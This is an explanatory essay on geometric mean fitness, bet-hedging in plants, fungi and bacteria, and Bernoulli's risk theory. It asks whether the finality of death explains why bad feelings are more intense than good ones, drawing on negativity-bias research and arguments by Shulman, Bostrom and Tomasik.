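# Geometric mean fitness and irrecoverable losses: do they explain why bad feelings are so intense?

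## How multiplication turns one zero into a permanent loss

Geometric mean fitness measures how well a hereditary type of organism reproduces over many generations. The size of each generation equals the size of the previous one multiplied by the average number of surviving offspring, so a single generation with no surviving offspring ends the type permanently, however well it did earlier. Biologists use this arithmetic to explain bet-hedging, in which organisms accept lower average reproductive success in exchange for less variation. Some writers on pain and pleasure also use it, or a looser argument from the finality of death, to explain why losses weigh more than gains and why bad experiences are more intense than good ones. Their explanation combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that losses reduce the number of offspring more than gains increase it, that losses influence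 choices more than gains do, and that losses feel more intense.

### Two kinds of average

Suppose an annual plant reproduces without sex, so every seedling inherits its parent's genotype, the full set of its genes. In 99 years out of 100, each plant leaves 2 surviving offspring and dies. In the hundredth year, a drought kills every seedling. The arithmetic mean, the sum of the outcomes divided by their number, is (99 × 2 + 0) / 100 = 1.98. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n outcomes, is the hundredth root of 2 × 2 × … × 2 × 0, which is 0. No plants are left after the drought, even though the arithmetic mean is close to a doubling every year.

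A labourer who earns 2 coins a day, but nothing on the hundredth day, has 198 coins that evening and 200 the next, so the bad day costs him only 2 coins. A plant whose descendants double in number every good year has 1,024 of them after ten good years. If a drought then kills them all, the next good year doubles zero, and neither the earlier success nor the later good weather makes any difference. The biologist Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, makes the same point without a zero. A genotype with twice the average success in one generation and three times the average in the next ends up with six times the average, where adding would give five.

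Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring, either of one individual or averaged over all carriers of a genotype. A lineage is all the carriers of one genotype, followed through the generations. It can survive a zero in one individual's fitness, but not a zero in the average. *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered* (Yasui, 2022) gives the example of three mothers with the same genotype who leave 7, 10 and 0 offspring, an average of 5.67. The childless mother lowers the average but cannot bring it to zero, because the offspring of mothers in the same generation are added together. The averages of successive generations are multiplied, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. In another of Yasui's examples, a lineage averages 6.585 offspring, then 100, then 0, and its geometric mean is 0. The drought ends the plant lineage because it strikes every carrier at once. One animal's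 death from a snakebite does not end its lineage unless that animal was the last carrier.

An absorbing state, in mathematics, is one that cannot be left once entered. Death is an absorbing state for an individual, as extinction is for a lineage and bankruptcy is for a gambler without credit. In *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023) match terms from biology and finance, pairing population size with capital and the probability of extinction with the probability of bankruptcy. They also say the match is imperfect, because no cell surveys the whole population and decides for it as an investor does with capital. Each cell responds to its surroundings by itself.

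### What chance does to a lineage

A drought that arrives punctually every hundredth year is a simplification. Suppose instead that every generation runs a 1% risk of total failure, whatever happened before. The lineage gets through one generation with probability 0.99 and through a hundred with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The chance of survival falls below one half after 69 generations and below 1% before 500. Yet the expected number of plants, which is the average over all possible histories, keeps growing by a factor of 1.98 per generation. For a lineage that began with one plant and has unlimited room, it is about $4.6 \times 10^{29}$ after a hundred generations. That figure averages the 63% of histories in which no plants exist with the 37% in which there are $2^{100}$ of them.

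*The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) describes a population of 10 that has an even chance each year of tripling or dying out. After three years, it has a 7/8 chance of being extinct and a 1/8 chance of numbering 270, so its expected size is 33.75. The expected size grows by 50% a year, but Sober still advises expecting extinction. *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) had already shown the general result that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches 1.

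Their result holds even if the growth factor, the number by which a lineage or population multiplies in one generation, is never zero. In one of their examples, which Sober retells, the growth factor is 1.1 in an average of nine years out of ten and 0.3 in the other. The arithmetic mean is 1.02 and the geometric mean is about 0.97, so a typical population shrinks by some 3% a year. A population can in principle recover from a 70% loss, but this takes thirteen good years, and on average there are only nine for each bad one. A growth factor of zero is the limiting case, where no number of good years is enough.

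Because products are awkward to handle, biologists usually take logarithms, which turn them into sums. The long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithm of the growth factor. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, derive it in a few lines. If a population starts at size $N_0$ and multiplies by the growth factors $W_1, W_2, \dots, W_t$, then

$$\frac{1}{t}\left(\ln N_t - \ln N_0\right) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{u=1}^{t} \ln W_u .$$

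When the environment varies independently from one generation to the next, the right-hand side approaches the expected value of $\ln W$ as $t$ grows. This is the long-run growth rate, which equals the logarithm of the geometric mean. In the example with factors of 1.1 and 0.3, it is about −0.035. If two lineages in a fluctuating environment have large populations and no crowding, the one with the higher long-run growth rate will eventually outnumber the other.

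The formula breaks down when a growth factor is zero, which is the case that interests writers on irrecoverable loss. Autzen and Okasha state it for growth factors above zero, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and so is any average that includes it. A lineage with a one-in-a-million risk of total failure per generation has a geometric mean of 0, the same as a lineage with a one-in-a-hundred risk, although their chances of surviving a hundred generations are 99.99% and 37%. A geometric mean of 0 means that a lineage will eventually die out, but it doesn't show how soon. Every real lineage runs some risk of extinction, so every one would have a geometric mean of 0. Over a limited period, a large enough benefit can often make a tiny risk of extinction worth running, even though that risk makes the geometric mean 0.

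Even without zeros, the geometric mean is only a rough guide to survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals. They held the geometric mean of the growth factor at 0.95 and varied how far the good years differed from the bad. The share of populations alive after 100 generations rose as the swings grew wider. All these populations were heading for extinction, and wider swings only delayed it, but a rule of "less variance, better survival" would have predicted the opposite result. Autzen and Okasha conclude that no measure of fitness is correct for every model and every question. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt any conclusion about all animals drawn from the geometric mean alone.

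### Bernoulli's gambler

The idea of measuring risk by the geometric mean is much older than its use in biology. The earliest source Stearns found was a 1738 Latin paper by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Mathematicians of the time valued a gamble at its arithmetic mean. Bernoulli objected that a gamble's value depends on the wealth of the person taking it. In his example, a very poor man whose ticket gives him an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price.

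Bernoulli assumed that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what its owner already has. The benefit of wealth therefore grows with its logarithm, and the value of a gamble depends on the geometric mean of the possible final fortunes. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin toss will end with 50 or 150. The arithmetic mean is still 100, but the geometric mean is $\sqrt{50 \times 150}$, less than 87, so by this measure the fair game costs the player more than 13 ducats. The same stake costs a player with 200 ducats only a little over 6. If a player stakes everything, one possible outcome is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero as well. Bernoulli says such a man "acts like a simpleton", however large the prize.

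Bernoulli counted the capacity to earn as part of a person's fortune, even a beggar's talent for begging, and held that a person has nothing only when starving to death. So a merchant who loses all his ships is not at zero, which in the formula is much closer to death than to ordinary bankruptcy.

Bernoulli and the biologists arrive at the same formula for different reasons. Bernoulli started from how much good a ducat does its owner, and his argument applies to a single toss, whereas the biologists start from generations that multiply over a long series. Stearns translates Bernoulli's argument into biology by replacing fortune with fitness and possible outcomes with successive generations, but calls the analogy suggestive rather than exact. Bernoulli also printed a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer set the fair price of a gamble at the sum whose loss would pain him as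 much as he expected the gain to please him, though Cramer had no measurements of anyone's pain.

### From lost offspring to bad feelings

The argument from irrecoverable losses to intense bad feelings has four links:

1. Some losses, death above all, are final.
2. Natural selection penalises genotypes that expose their carriers to such losses.
3. Animals therefore behave cautiously.
4. They therefore feel bad things intensely.

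The 2002 Geneva risk lecture, *Weber's law and the biological evolution of risk preferences*, extends the mathematics above to behaviour. It offers a proof that a population whose members choose to maximise the expected logarithm will, with a probability approaching certainty, outgrow any population that chooses differently. The lecture compares this result with the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, under which the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. The resemblance is striking, but the proof concerns which choices prevail, and doesn't establish how loud a noise seems or how unpleasant a wound feels, which are two separate questions.

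A loss asymmetry is any case in which a loss counts for more than a gain of equal size. The asymmetry can be in fitness, in choice or in feeling, and it helps to specify which. Risk aversion concerns choice. It is the preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same arithmetic mean, such as 100 ducats in hand over an even chance of 50 or 150. Bernoulli's gambler is risk-averse, and increasingly so as the stake approaches the whole fortune.

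Loss aversion is also a pattern in people's choices, and it is often confused with risk aversion. It means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, even when both are small. Gains and losses are measured from a reference point, often what the person has now. Suppose someone who owns 10,000 ducats is offered a fair coin toss to win or lose 10. By Bernoulli's rule, taking the gamble is equivalent to losing about 0.005 ducats, and Bernoulli himself noted that the arithmetic mean works well enough for trifling stakes. If she refuses to risk her 10 ducats for less than 20, she is loss-averse. The danger of ruin is far too small to explain her refusal, so a theory that explains caution about death may not explain loss aversion.

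A negative feeling is an unpleasant experience, which is different from avoidance behaviour. A plant whose seeds sprout over several years spreads its risk, because one drought cannot kill them all, and a botanist can describe this fully without assuming that the seeds feel anything. *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports from eight studies with 4,999 participants that comparison with a reference point changes how people feel about bad outcomes more than how they feel about good ones. The same loss of ten ducats can therefore hurt more or less depending on what it is compared with.

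There are three views on whether the mathematics that explains caution also explains the intensity of bad feelings. The first is that irrecoverable losses do explain it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* summarises the reasoning before answering an objection that builds on it: deadly injuries typically reduce reproduction more than successes such as sex increase it, and experience plausibly reflects the difference. The second view is that the mathematics explains caution but leaves feeling open. The blog post *Why would evolution favor more bad?* can support this view. It treats good and bad outcomes as relative, so walking away from a snake is the better outcome just as a bite is the worse one, and it finds no evolutionary reason to expect bad feelings to dominate. The third view is that the intensity of feelings depends on the burden and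 reliability of signals. It takes up an idea in the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, where death and bankruptcy serve as a slow outer test that trains a faster but more fallible inner signal.

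## When natural selection favours lower variance

Natural selection can eliminate a genotype that never has a year of total failure, if it grows more slowly than a rival over many generations. A genotype with steady results can displace one with a higher arithmetic mean fitness, and this can be proved in a few steps from the formula for the long-run growth rate.

### A race between two genotypes

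Let A and B be two genotypes of an annual plant, and let $W_{A,u}$ and $W_{B,u}$ be their average numbers of surviving offspring per plant in year $u$. Each year multiplies the number of A plants by one factor and the number of B plants by another. After $t$ years, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{N_A(t)}{N_B(t)} = \frac{N_A(0)}{N_B(0)} \times \frac{W_{A,1}}{W_{B,1}} \times \frac{W_{A,2}}{W_{B,2}} \times \dots \times \frac{W_{A,t}}{W_{B,t}} .$$

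Crowding makes no difference to this ratio if it removes the same share of both genotypes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{N_A(t)}{N_B(t)} = \ln\frac{N_A(0)}{N_B(0)} + \sum_{u=1}^{t}\left(\ln W_{A,u} - \ln W_{B,u}\right).$$

If the weather varies independently from year to year, then by the law of large numbers, the average yearly step in the sum approaches its expected value over many years. This value is the difference between A's and B's long-run growth rates, which equals the logarithm of $G_A/G_B$, where $G$ is the geometric mean. If $G_A$ is even slightly larger than $G_B$, the sum eventually passes any limit, and A's share of the population approaches 100%, however large B's head start.

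Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, trace this rule to Dempster (1955) and to Lewontin and Cohen, among others. Cohen had already used it in 1966 to calculate what share of a plant's seeds should germinate each year. Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, warn against the common shortcut of justifying the geometric mean only by the fact that growth factors multiply. The expected population size is also a product, yet it grows at the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is justified because the genotype with the higher one ends up ahead in almost every long history.

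### Wet years and dry years

Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate the rule with an example from Seger and Brockmann (1987). Wet and dry years are equally likely, every plant in the population has the same weather, and no seed can detect which kind of year is coming. The table gives the average success of four genotypes, on a scale where 1 might stand for 100 seeds.

| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
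|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Diversified | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean fitness of the four genotypes, yet it displaces either specialist. Over one dry year and one wet year, the wet-year specialist's numbers are multiplied by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the generalist's by 0.785 × 0.785 ≈ 0.616. The diversified genotype does even better, at about 0.633.

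These differences take a long time to show. Over a century with exactly 50 dry years, the ratio of generalists to wet-year specialists grows only 3.8-fold, and few centuries split so evenly. If the two start with equal numbers, the generalist has a 62% chance of being ahead after 10 years, 69% after 100 and 95% after 1,000. A biologist who watched them for a decade could easily conclude that selection favoured the specialist.

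The table also shows a loss asymmetry in fitness, even though no genotype in it comes near zero. The wet-year specialist's success is 0.2 above its mean in wet years and 0.2 below it in dry years. On the logarithmic scale that governs long-run growth, the fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is a change of 0.288 and the rise from 0.8 to 1 is a change of 0.223, so the loss weighs about 1.3 times as much as the equal gain. The asymmetry grows with larger swings. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 weighs 3.3 times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 1.5, and a fall to zero outweighs any finite gain. A theory that relies on this curve can therefore explain a strong asymmetry only if the losses take away most of what a lineage has.

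Starrfelt and Kokko add a second reason why variable success is a handicap. Natural selection changes each genotype's share of the population, and a genotype that already makes up most of the population cannot gain much. Suppose a genotype holds 99% of a population and its rival's numbers stay constant. If the common genotype doubles, its share rises by half a percentage point, and if it halves, its share falls by a full point. A genotype that holds 1% gains a full point if it doubles and loses half a point if it halves, so a rare genotype with variable success can expect to gain. In the rainfall example, the dry-year specialist's expected share rises while it makes up less than 44% of a population of specialists and falls when it makes up more. In a very large population, the geometric mean still determines which genotype eventually prevails.

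### Two ways to hedge

Under the strict definition that Starrfelt and Kokko use, a strategy counts as bet-hedging only if it lowers arithmetic mean fitness. A frog that raises more offspring on average by spawning in several nests is therefore not bet-hedging, and the higher average is enough to explain its behaviour.

The generalist is a conservative bet-hedger. Each of its plants does reasonably well in any weather, but never as well as a specialist does in a year that suits it. This form of bet-hedging most resembles caution in an animal, such as staying near a burrow even though there is less food there.

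In diversified bet-hedging, each seed has a 44% chance of growing into the dry-year form and a 56% chance of growing into the wet-year form, whatever the weather. In a dry year, the average success is 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.776. In a wet year, it is 0.44 × 0.58 + 0.56 × 1 ≈ 0.815. The average barely changes from year to year, but the success of individual plants still has a variance of 0.042, slightly more than the 0.040 of the wet-year specialist. The genotype succeeds because its plants don't all fail in the same year. Natural selection for lower variance in a lineage can therefore leave individuals as exposed to disaster as before.

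The two forms can also occur together, and Starrfelt and Kokko treat them as the ends of a continuum. Bacteria provide a natural example of diversification. Some populations contain a slower-growing form that is better able to survive a lethal dose of antibiotic (Libby, 2019). When there is no antibiotic, the slow cells reduce the population's growth.

Diversification can let a lineage grow even when each option alone would make it shrink. Okabe and Yoshimura describe a cabbage butterfly that can lay eggs in two habitats. In the better habitat, the growth factor is 5 in two years out of three, but grazing animals reduce it to 0.005 in the third. In the poorer habitat, it is always 0.7. A lineage that uses only the better habitat has an arithmetic mean growth factor of 3.3 but a geometric mean of 0.5, so it shrinks. A lineage that uses only the poorer habitat also shrinks. A lineage that lays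 62% of its eggs in the better habitat and the rest in the poorer one has a geometric mean of about 1.45, so it typically grows by about 45% a year.

### Variance as a shortcut

Biologists often replace the geometric mean with an approximation that needs only the arithmetic mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of a genotype's yearly success:

$$G \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

To derive it, write each year's growth factor as $\mu + \delta$, where $\delta$ is that year's deviation from the mean. Then

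$$\ln(\mu+\delta) = \ln\mu + \ln\left(1+\frac{\delta}{\mu}\right) \approx \ln\mu + \frac{\delta}{\mu} - \frac{\delta^2}{2\mu^2}.$$

Over many years, the term in $\delta$ averages to zero, because deviations above and below the mean cancel. The average of $\delta^2$ is the variance, so $\ln G \approx \ln\mu - \sigma^2/(2\mu^2)$, and converting back from logarithms gives the formula. For the wet-year specialist, with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.04, the formula gives 0.8 − 0.04/1.6 = 0.775, which agrees with the exact value to three decimal places.

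The derivation assumes that deviations are small compared with the mean, but a year of total failure is the largest possible downward deviation. The lineage that doubles in 99 years out of 100 and leaves nothing in the other has a mean of 1.98 and a variance of 0.0396. The approximation gives a geometric mean of 1.98 − 0.0396/3.96 = 1.97, but the true value is 0. In the drought year, $\delta/\mu$ is −1, so the logarithm is minus infinity. The shortened series replaces it with −1.5, which has a weight of only 1/100 in the average.

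The approximation is also inaccurate when fitness is close to zero. If one plant in a thousand survives the drought and leaves two offspring, the geometric mean is 1.87, but the formula gives 1.97. If one in a million survives, the geometric mean is 1.74, but the formula still gives 1.97.

Variance also does not distinguish rare disasters from rare windfalls. Suppose a second lineage has a growth factor of 1.95 in 99 years and 4.95 in the hundredth. It has the same arithmetic mean as the drought-stricken lineage, 1.98, but more than twice the variance, 0.089 against 0.040. The approximation therefore gives it a lower geometric mean, 1.96 against 1.97. Its true geometric mean is 1.97, while that of the drought-stricken lineage is 0. Natural selection would favour the second lineage despite its higher variance, because its growth factors are positively skewed, meaning that the unusual values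 are high ones. "Natural selection favours lower variance" is a convenient summary for small fluctuations, but it omits how bad the worst outcome is, which is what matters for the rare and total losses that interest writers on bad feelings.

### Seeds, spores and bacteria

Cohen's seed model is the standard application of the rule, and it does involve total failure. Each year, a fraction $g$ of a plant's seeds germinates. A seed that germinates in a good year yields $Y$ new seeds, and one that germinates in a bad year yields none. Seeds that stay in the soil survive until the next year with probability $s$. The growth factor is therefore $s(1-g) + gY$ in a good year and $s(1-g)$ in a bad one. If good years occur with probability $p$, the long-run growth rate is

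$$p\,\ln\big[s(1-g)+gY\big] + (1-p)\,\ln\big[s(1-g)\big],$$

and it is highest at

$$g^{*} = \frac{pY - s}{Y - s},$$

as long as this is above zero. When the yield $Y$ is large, $g^{*}$ is close to $p$, so the best share of seeds to germinate is roughly the share of good years.

Suppose four years in five are good, each germinating seed yields 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and half the dormant seeds survive each year. A plant whose seeds all germinate has an arithmetic mean fitness of 8, the highest possible, but a geometric mean of 0. A plant with 79% of its seeds germinating has an arithmetic mean of 6.4 and a geometric mean of 3.4. Keeping about a fifth of its seeds dormant lowers its arithmetic mean by a fifth, but it can no longer lose everything in a single bad year.

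In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) tested this model on a fungus whose spores can lie dormant like seeds. They exposed it to five regimes with different frequencies of unpredictable "bad years" and let the fraction of dormant spores evolve. Across 12 genetic lineages and 88 independently evolving samples, the final dormant fraction was proportional to the frequency of bad years, as expected if selection maximised the geometric mean. If selection had maximised the arithmetic mean, dormancy should have disappeared wherever the probability of a bad year was below one half.

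Dormancy rose in samples that began with too little of it and fell in those that began with too much. This is strong evidence, because a general advantage of dormancy in the laboratory would have moved every sample in the same direction. But it covers only spores under a schedule that the experimenters set. In nature, the frequency of bad years changes, and other pressures also act on dormancy.

Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) imposed total losses directly in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*. They grew 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* through 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. Each round lasted until some cells formed colonies that looked different from their immediate ancestor's. The researchers then started the next round with cells from a single colony of the new type and discarded everything else, so the most common type in effect had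 a fitness of zero at every transfer, however well it had grown.

In most lines, a new mutation produced each new appearance. But two of the 12 evolved a genotype whose cells switched at random between having an outer capsule and having none. Each formed both opaque and translucent colonies, so it always had a different-looking colony for the next transfer. Both genotypes lasted for the remaining seven rounds. None of the control lines, which the researchers always continued from colonies of the ancestral type, evolved switching.

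The researchers sequenced the genome of one of the two and found nine mutations. Adding the ninth to the genotype's immediate ancestor made it switch, and reversing it in the switching genotype stopped the switching. The earlier mutations also mattered. When the researchers repeated one round, switching evolved in 3 of 36 cultures of the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 cultures of the original strain.

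The experiment's design made bet-hedging less of a disadvantage than usual. Normally, some of a bet-hedger's offspring suit the present conditions poorly and lose out to competitors. Beaumont and colleagues removed the competitors at every transfer, and they say that faster-growing genotypes would otherwise have eliminated the switching one. The ninth mutation also made its carriers grow better in still broth, which is how the genotype became common enough for the researchers to find. The experiment therefore shows that repeated total losses can preserve random switching once it has appeared. It does not show that the long-term benefit of switching outweighs an ordinary short-term disadvantage. The fungus experiment is more informative on that question.

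Experiments have not always supported the theory. *Adaptation to Temporally Fluctuating Environments by the Evolution of Maternal Effects* (2016) describes populations whose embryos went without oxygen in some generations but not others, in an unpredictable order. The theory predicted that mothers would evolve to vary the amount of glycogen, a stored sugar, among their eggs, so that some would survive with or without oxygen. That variation did not increase, and it may have decreased. The researchers grant that mechanisms they did not characterise could also have evolved, but argue that their results count against randomising effects of any kind.

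Gianella, Bradford and Guzzon (2021), in *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms*, attribute bet-hedging to hundreds of species of flowering plants, mainly through their seeds. Okabe and colleagues cite field studies of desert annuals that support Cohen's predicted link between rainfall and the share of seeds that germinate. This correlation is weaker evidence than the fungus experiment because delayed germination can have other benefits, such as less crowding among sibling seedlings. Still, hedging appears in plants, fungi and bacteria, which have no brains, so selection for lower variance need not produce fear or pain.

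### When every genotype can lose everything

The geometric mean rule has its most serious problem with irrecoverable losses, which are supposed to make it important. Every real lineage runs some risk of extinction, so a reckless genotype and a very careful one both have a geometric mean fitness of zero, and the rule cannot rank them.

Even when only one of two genotypes can fail completely, the rule can predict the wrong winner. Suppose a steady genotype exactly replaces itself every generation. Its rival grows by 2% per generation but has a one-in-a-million chance each generation of losing every carrier. The rival's geometric mean is 0, so the rule favours the steady genotype. But after 1,000 generations the rival has a 99.9% chance of still existing, and if it does, its numbers relative to the steady genotype will have grown by a factor of about 400 million. Its cumulative risk of total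 failure reaches one half only after about 690,000 generations. In a population of ordinary size, the last steady plant will have died long before then, so none will be left to benefit if the rival fails.

A biologist can repair the comparison by leaving out disasters that kill all genotypes alike, since these don't affect the ratio between genotypes beforehand. For the remaining risks, the biologist can choose a period and calculate separately how likely each genotype is to survive it and how fast it grows if it does. Both repairs give total loss a finite weight, which depends on its probability and the length of the period. Knowing that a loss is final is therefore not enough to determine how strongly selection should act against it. For example, a one-in-a-million risk of total loss may be worth taking for a 2% gain, but a one-in-ten risk is not.

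Natural selection can also favour a riskier genotype that takes over between disasters and then dies out in the next one. *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes* (Haaland and Botero, 2019) simulated populations of up to 5,000 birds nesting in reeds beside a river. Predators took more chicks from higher nests, and floods destroyed nests below a certain height. In a dry year, a nest just above flood level produced 0.6 times as many chicks as a nest on the ground. When floods covered the whole area, the geometric mean fitness of ground nesting was 0, so the geometric mean rule favoured high nests. But when floods came in only one year in twenty and the birds nested once or twice in their lives, ground nesters typically replaced high nesters between floods. Over twenty dry years, the ratio of ground nesters to high nesters grows by a factor of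 about 27,000. When the next flood arrived, the population often died out.

### Other measures for shorter periods

If the question is which lineage is most likely to survive, the geometric mean is not always the best measure. Okabe and Yoshimura calculate the chance that a population will be at or below some small size $K$ after $t$ generations. Write $m$ for the average and $v$ for the standard deviation of the logarithm of the growth factor. For large $t$, the chance is approximately

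$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(K/N_0) - t\,m}{v\sqrt{t}}\right),$$

where $N_0$ is the starting size and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Over a long period, the chance is lowest for the strategy with the highest ratio $m/v$, whereas the fastest long-run growth requires the highest $m$. For the cabbage butterfly, fastest growth means laying 62% of the eggs in the risky habitat, and the lowest chance of near-extinction means laying 41% there. Both measures recommend spreading the eggs, but they disagree about how much growth to give up for safety.

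Okabe and colleagues also found that the ranking can change with the length of the period. They simulated the two specialists from the rainfall example and a genotype that produces both forms in equal shares. They treated the growth factors as numbers of offspring, so every population shrank from its initial 100 individuals. The mixed genotype, which has the highest geometric mean, was the most likely to survive for the first 30 generations. After 40 generations, the wet-year specialist was more likely to survive, though by then fewer than 2% of the populations could still have been alive. The differences were so small that the researchers needed a million simulated histories to confirm them. The reversal matters little for any real plant, but it is a counterexample to the claim that one number ranks strategies over every period. In another of their examples, with two habitats, spreading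 offspring improved survival, much as the geometric mean had predicted.

Population size also matters. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, examined the classical prediction that a bet-hedger evolves if and only if its geometric mean fitness exceeds its competitor's. As Okabe and colleagues summarise their results, the odds of taking over a population can reverse at a size of about 100 when the two geometric means differ by about 0.01. In a population that small, chance can eliminate a genotype before enough generations have passed for the law of large numbers to apply.

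A preference for steady fitness also does not always imply a preference for steady rewards. *Navigating Uncertainty* (Calvo, Muñoz and Galla, 2024) distinguishes fitness from payoff, the immediate benefit of an action, such as food. In its model, a mutant competes with the residents of a finite population. If the mutant's payoff exceeds theirs by $d$, its chance of replacing a resident when the two compete is $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, where $\beta$ measures the strength of selection. Because this chance cannot fall below zero, a terrible payoff lowers it little more than a bad one does.

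Suppose $\beta$ is 1, conditions change quickly, and a mutant's payoff is 1 point above the residents' nine times in ten and 9 points below it the tenth time. Its average payoff equals theirs, but its average chance of replacing a resident is 0.66, against 0.5 for a mutant that always equals them, so selection favours the variable mutant. When conditions change slowly, Calvo and colleagues find that a mutant with a lower average payoff than the residents can sometimes improve its chances by having more variable payoffs, because one long favourable spell may be enough for it to take over. How willing an animal should be to risk a meal therefore depends on how meals translate into offspring. Selection favours caution if missing one meal means starvation, but the same loss may hardly affect the fitness of an animal with ample reserves.

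## The view that irrecoverable losses explain intense bad feelings

Writers who attribute the intensity of bad feelings to the finality of death usually start with evidence about people, then explain it by evolution. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed psychological research on subjects including money, sex, smells and first impressions, and concluded that bad events affect people more than good events of the same kind. In thought experiments, people reported more distress at losing a sum of money than joy at gaining it. In a study of everyday life, a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on it.

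Some of the comparisons are uneven. About a year later, lottery winners were no happier than other people, whereas people paralyzed in accidents were less happy. Baumeister and colleagues concede that nobody can show that winning the lottery is as large a change as becoming paralyzed. The thought experiments with money are fairer, because the gain and the loss are the same amount.

The review also points out that psychologists have no positive counterpart to the concept of trauma, a single event that can damage someone's health, mood and behaviour for years. Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), credit Baumeister and colleagues with this argument. They add that brief contact with a cockroach ruins a delicious meal, but no delicious food will make a plate of cockroaches edible.

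Baumeister and colleagues use the "strength" of a bad event to mean its causal impact, which can be larger, more consistent or more lasting than that of a good event. An event can change someone's behaviour for years even if it didn't feel especially intense at the time. Much of their evidence therefore supports the claim that bad events matter more than good ones. Only some of it, such as reports of distress over lost money, concerns how bad the events feel.

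Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how general the pattern is. One of the 2001 reviewers says in a later interview, the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, that the team searched hard for cases where good is stronger, all else being equal, and found none. The reviewer has heard of none since. Rozin and Royzman call the bias "far from universal" and note that loss aversion does not always occur. Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, argues that psychologists should reject the principle altogether. The evolutionary argument could still hold despite some exceptions in everyday life, because it mainly concerns the extremes, where the worst pains seem to exceed the best pleasures.

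### How death enters the explanation

Baumeister and colleagues argue that a person who overlooks an opportunity may regret it later, but a person who ignores danger "even once may end up maimed or dead". People who attended more closely to bad things would therefore have been more likely to survive and pass on their genes. Baumeister and colleagues call this argument "admittedly speculative" and also offer explanations that do not depend on death. For example, bad feelings may last because they signal that something has to change, while good feelings fade so that people keep looking for more.

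Rozin and Royzman give four evolutionary reasons for the bias, and the first is that death is "a final, irreversible event". An animal usually has several chances to reproduce, and death ends all of them. They suggest that loss aversion might therefore vary with age, since an old animal has less reproduction left to lose. A difference between the sexes might also appear around menopause, because women's capacity to reproduce declines more with age than men's. They add that older people can still improve the prospects of their children and grandchildren, which would weaken any effect of age.

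Rozin and Royzman's other three reasons would hold even if death were not final. Dangers call for a choice among more responses, such as fleeing, freezing or fighting. They often develop quickly, and some spread, as germs do. Only the spreading involves multiplication, and it is the threat that multiplies. The two researchers doubt that any one theory accounts for the whole bias, so they treat the finality of death as one cause among several.

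### Deadly injury and orgasm

The best-known version of the argument that deals directly with pain and pleasure is a single sentence in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, a 2012 blog post by Carl Shulman. Shulman suggests that, in humans, orgasm may be less pleasant than deadly injury is painful, because death reduces reproductive success far more than one sex act increases it. As Knutsson (2017) observes in a reply, the post is mainly about how much pleasure or pain a given amount of energy could produce, and it mentions intensity only a couple of times.

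Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a person can lose a lot of reproductive fitness in a short time much more easily than gain it. A few moments in a fire can end all of someone's remaining chances to reproduce. No single meal matters as much, because starvation takes weeks, and a minute of mating produces very few children on average. Natural selection may therefore have favored making the pain of injury more intensely motivating, second by second, than any pleasure.

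An example with invented numbers shows why "second by second" matters. Suppose an animal can still expect two surviving offspring, and ten seconds in a fire give it an even chance of dying. The fire reduces its expected offspring by one, or 0.1 per second. Suppose a ten-minute mating produces 0.05 surviving offspring on average, or about 0.00008 per second. The stakes of the fire are 20 times those of the mating in total, but 1,200 times per second. The view therefore predicts a far greater difference between pain and pleasure if feelings correspond to the stakes of each moment than if they correspond to those of the whole event. Shulman and Bostrom's choice to measure stakes second by second suits emergencies, in which a second's delay can be fatal.

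Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, uses Shulman's argument to explain why most people would refuse any wonderful experience if they had to endure torture for the same number of minutes to get it. In his summary, the worst single event for an organism is to lose all its future reproduction at once. The best is to gain some chance of starting one pregnancy, or a quick rise in power or status that may later attract mates. Natural selection would then have made a moment of disaster feel worse than a moment of success feels good.

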